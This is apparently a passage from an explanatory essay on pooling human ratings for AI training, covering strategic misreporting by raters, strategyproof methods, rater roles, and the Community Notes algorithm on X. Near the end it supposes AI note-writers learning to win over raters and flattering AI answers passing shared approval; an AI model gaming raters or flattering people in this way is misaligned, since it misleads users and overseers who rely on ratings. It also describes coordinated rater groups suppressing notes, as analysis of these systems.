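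If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail, he cancels the second rater's liking for warmth, so only detail counts and training favours B. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single rater who misreports can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

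Preventing this completely can make the results much worse for raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. With k raters, the worst-case result of any strategyproof method gives them, on average, at most 1/k of the benefit of the best possible result, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. This is a worst case over all possible preferences, so real losses could be much smaller.

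The same researchers therefore propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much each rater values each quality, then limits the effect of exaggeration by using the median rater's value, with an allowance for uncertainty. If developers can vary the qualities independently, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks as raters make more comparisons, and roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. These results are theoretical, and the researchers ran no experiment on real raters. The median also does not protect against an honest majority with a shared bias.

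Ordinary pooled training gives people other reasons to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that it can act like a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns points for every rival ranked below it. A voter can therefore help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that training approaches a strategyproof voting rule if raters can change only which answer they choose, not how strongly they appear to prefer it. But accurate raters then cannot show that they are surer than the others, whereas a trader can do so by betting more.

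### Errors and differences in values

Giving the eighty less weight is easy to justify if they have missed a factual error. It is harder to justify if they understood both answers and preferred the kinder one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- **Extension:** raters apply the developer's own standards to more cases than the developer could judge alone.
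- **Evidence:** raters provide information about some fact, which may be a moral or social one.
- **Authority:** raters have a right to help decide what the model does, for example as representatives of the public.

If raters serve as evidence, greater accuracy is a good reason to give some of them more weight. If they extend the developer's standards, the reason would be that they apply those standards more faithfully. But if raters have authority, the fact that the twenty are outnumbered is not a sign that they are right, and giving them extra votes would need a political or moral justification, such as protecting people whom the model's answers could harm.

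The paper recommends splitting the rating task and handling each part according to the role that fits it. A developer could ask the 100 raters whether each answer contains a false claim, and separately which tone they prefer. The twenty's answers could count for more on the first question and equally on the second. Where raters' values really differ, matching the range of preferences, as Slocum and colleagues propose, may be fairer than letting either side win every time.

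The two kinds of disagreement are hard to separate in existing data. Raters may choose different answers because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this calls for clearer instructions rather than new weights. The harm ratings in their data have no agreed right answer either, so the 18.6% of verdicts that were reversed are evidence that the choice of raters matters, but they don't establish which raters should prevail.

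### Community Notes

Community Notes, a large system on the social media platform X, gives people influence according to their viewpoints instead of their number. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Users had written about 2.75 million notes by June 2026, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Meta adopted the system's published algorithm in January 2025.

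Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes its main formula. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0 for not helpful or 0.5 for in between, and the program predicts it as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term accounts for viewpoint, where f_u is the rater's position on a single scale and f_n is the note's. The program estimates these positions from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further tests.

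Suppose that eighty raters with a position of 0.5 call a note helpful, and twenty with a position of −0.5 call it unhelpful. If all of them normally give an average rating of 0.4, the note has to satisfy

i_n + 0.5f_n = 0.6 and i_n − 0.5f_n = −0.4.

The solution is i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 1, so the note fails both tests despite 80% approval. Ignoring the penalties in the fitting, the result would be the same if the raters split fifty-fifty or ninety-ten. If all 100 rated the note helpful, i_n would be 0.6 and f_n 0, so the note would pass.

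The smaller side can therefore block a note the larger side likes, whether or not the smaller side is right. Raters also earn standing when their ratings match the status notes eventually receive. This resembles weighting raters by agreement with the consensus, except that the consensus has to include people who usually disagree. A rater who sees an error that both sides miss would still lose standing.

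#### Accuracy, delay and unpublished notes

The notes seem accurate. Laprevotte cites one study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other studies in which notes reduced the sharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62%. But a system can achieve high accuracy by publishing very little, and these results do not show how many accurate notes are never published.

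X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta reports publishing 6%. Earlier studies found that notes typically appear after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. Among health-related notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict. Nearly 88% of these notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. Later ratings can also remove a published note, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains.

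Much of the delay comes from a safeguard against small numbers of ratings. The fitting pulls a note's helpfulness towards zero as if the note had about nine extra ratings with no support. If raters score a note 0.6 above what the rest of the formula predicts, it needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. If they score it 0.5 above, it needs 36. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every test in the main formula except this one, and found that a third would pass it with enough further ratings of the same quality. Many never get those ratings, and 44% of the older notes in this group received none after the first day from contributors who had earned standing.

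Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as it was for several notes that X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side of the viewpoint scale. Applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule would have published about 75% of the notes that X published and 35,945 others. A broader sample of raters found these extra notes about as helpful as the notes that only X published. For notes that both would publish, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours. The ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, and a replay of old data cannot show how people would have reacted to the extra notes.

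A looser rule could also make the system easier to manipulate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters with known biases. Coordinated groups making up 5 to 20% of raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while hardly affecting other notes. The share needed depended on how polarised the remaining raters were.

#### Notes written by AI

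Since July 2025, X has allowed people to submit notes written by AI systems, which human users rate in the same way as other notes. This makes writing faster but does not shorten the wait for ratings, as *Better with Experience* (2026) points out in a study of health notes, only 10.1% of which ended up rated helpful. More notes could lengthen the wait unless the number of raters also grows.

AI writers could also learn what raters on both sides like. Writers trained to get notes published would have the same incentive as AI debaters trained to win over a judge. Agreement between opposing sides protects against claims that appeal to only one side, but not against mistakes that appeal to both.

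The same limit would apply to rating AI answers. If people on both sides of the viewpoint scale like flattery, the formula counts their shared approval as helpfulness and the flattering answer passes. If raters were divided mainly by whether they like flattery, the eighty and the twenty would be at opposite ends of the scale, and the flattering answer would fail. The correct, blunt answer would also fail if only the twenty approved of it. *Community Notes* (2025) reports a similar criticism, that the existing system may neglect claims that people can verify but still argue about.
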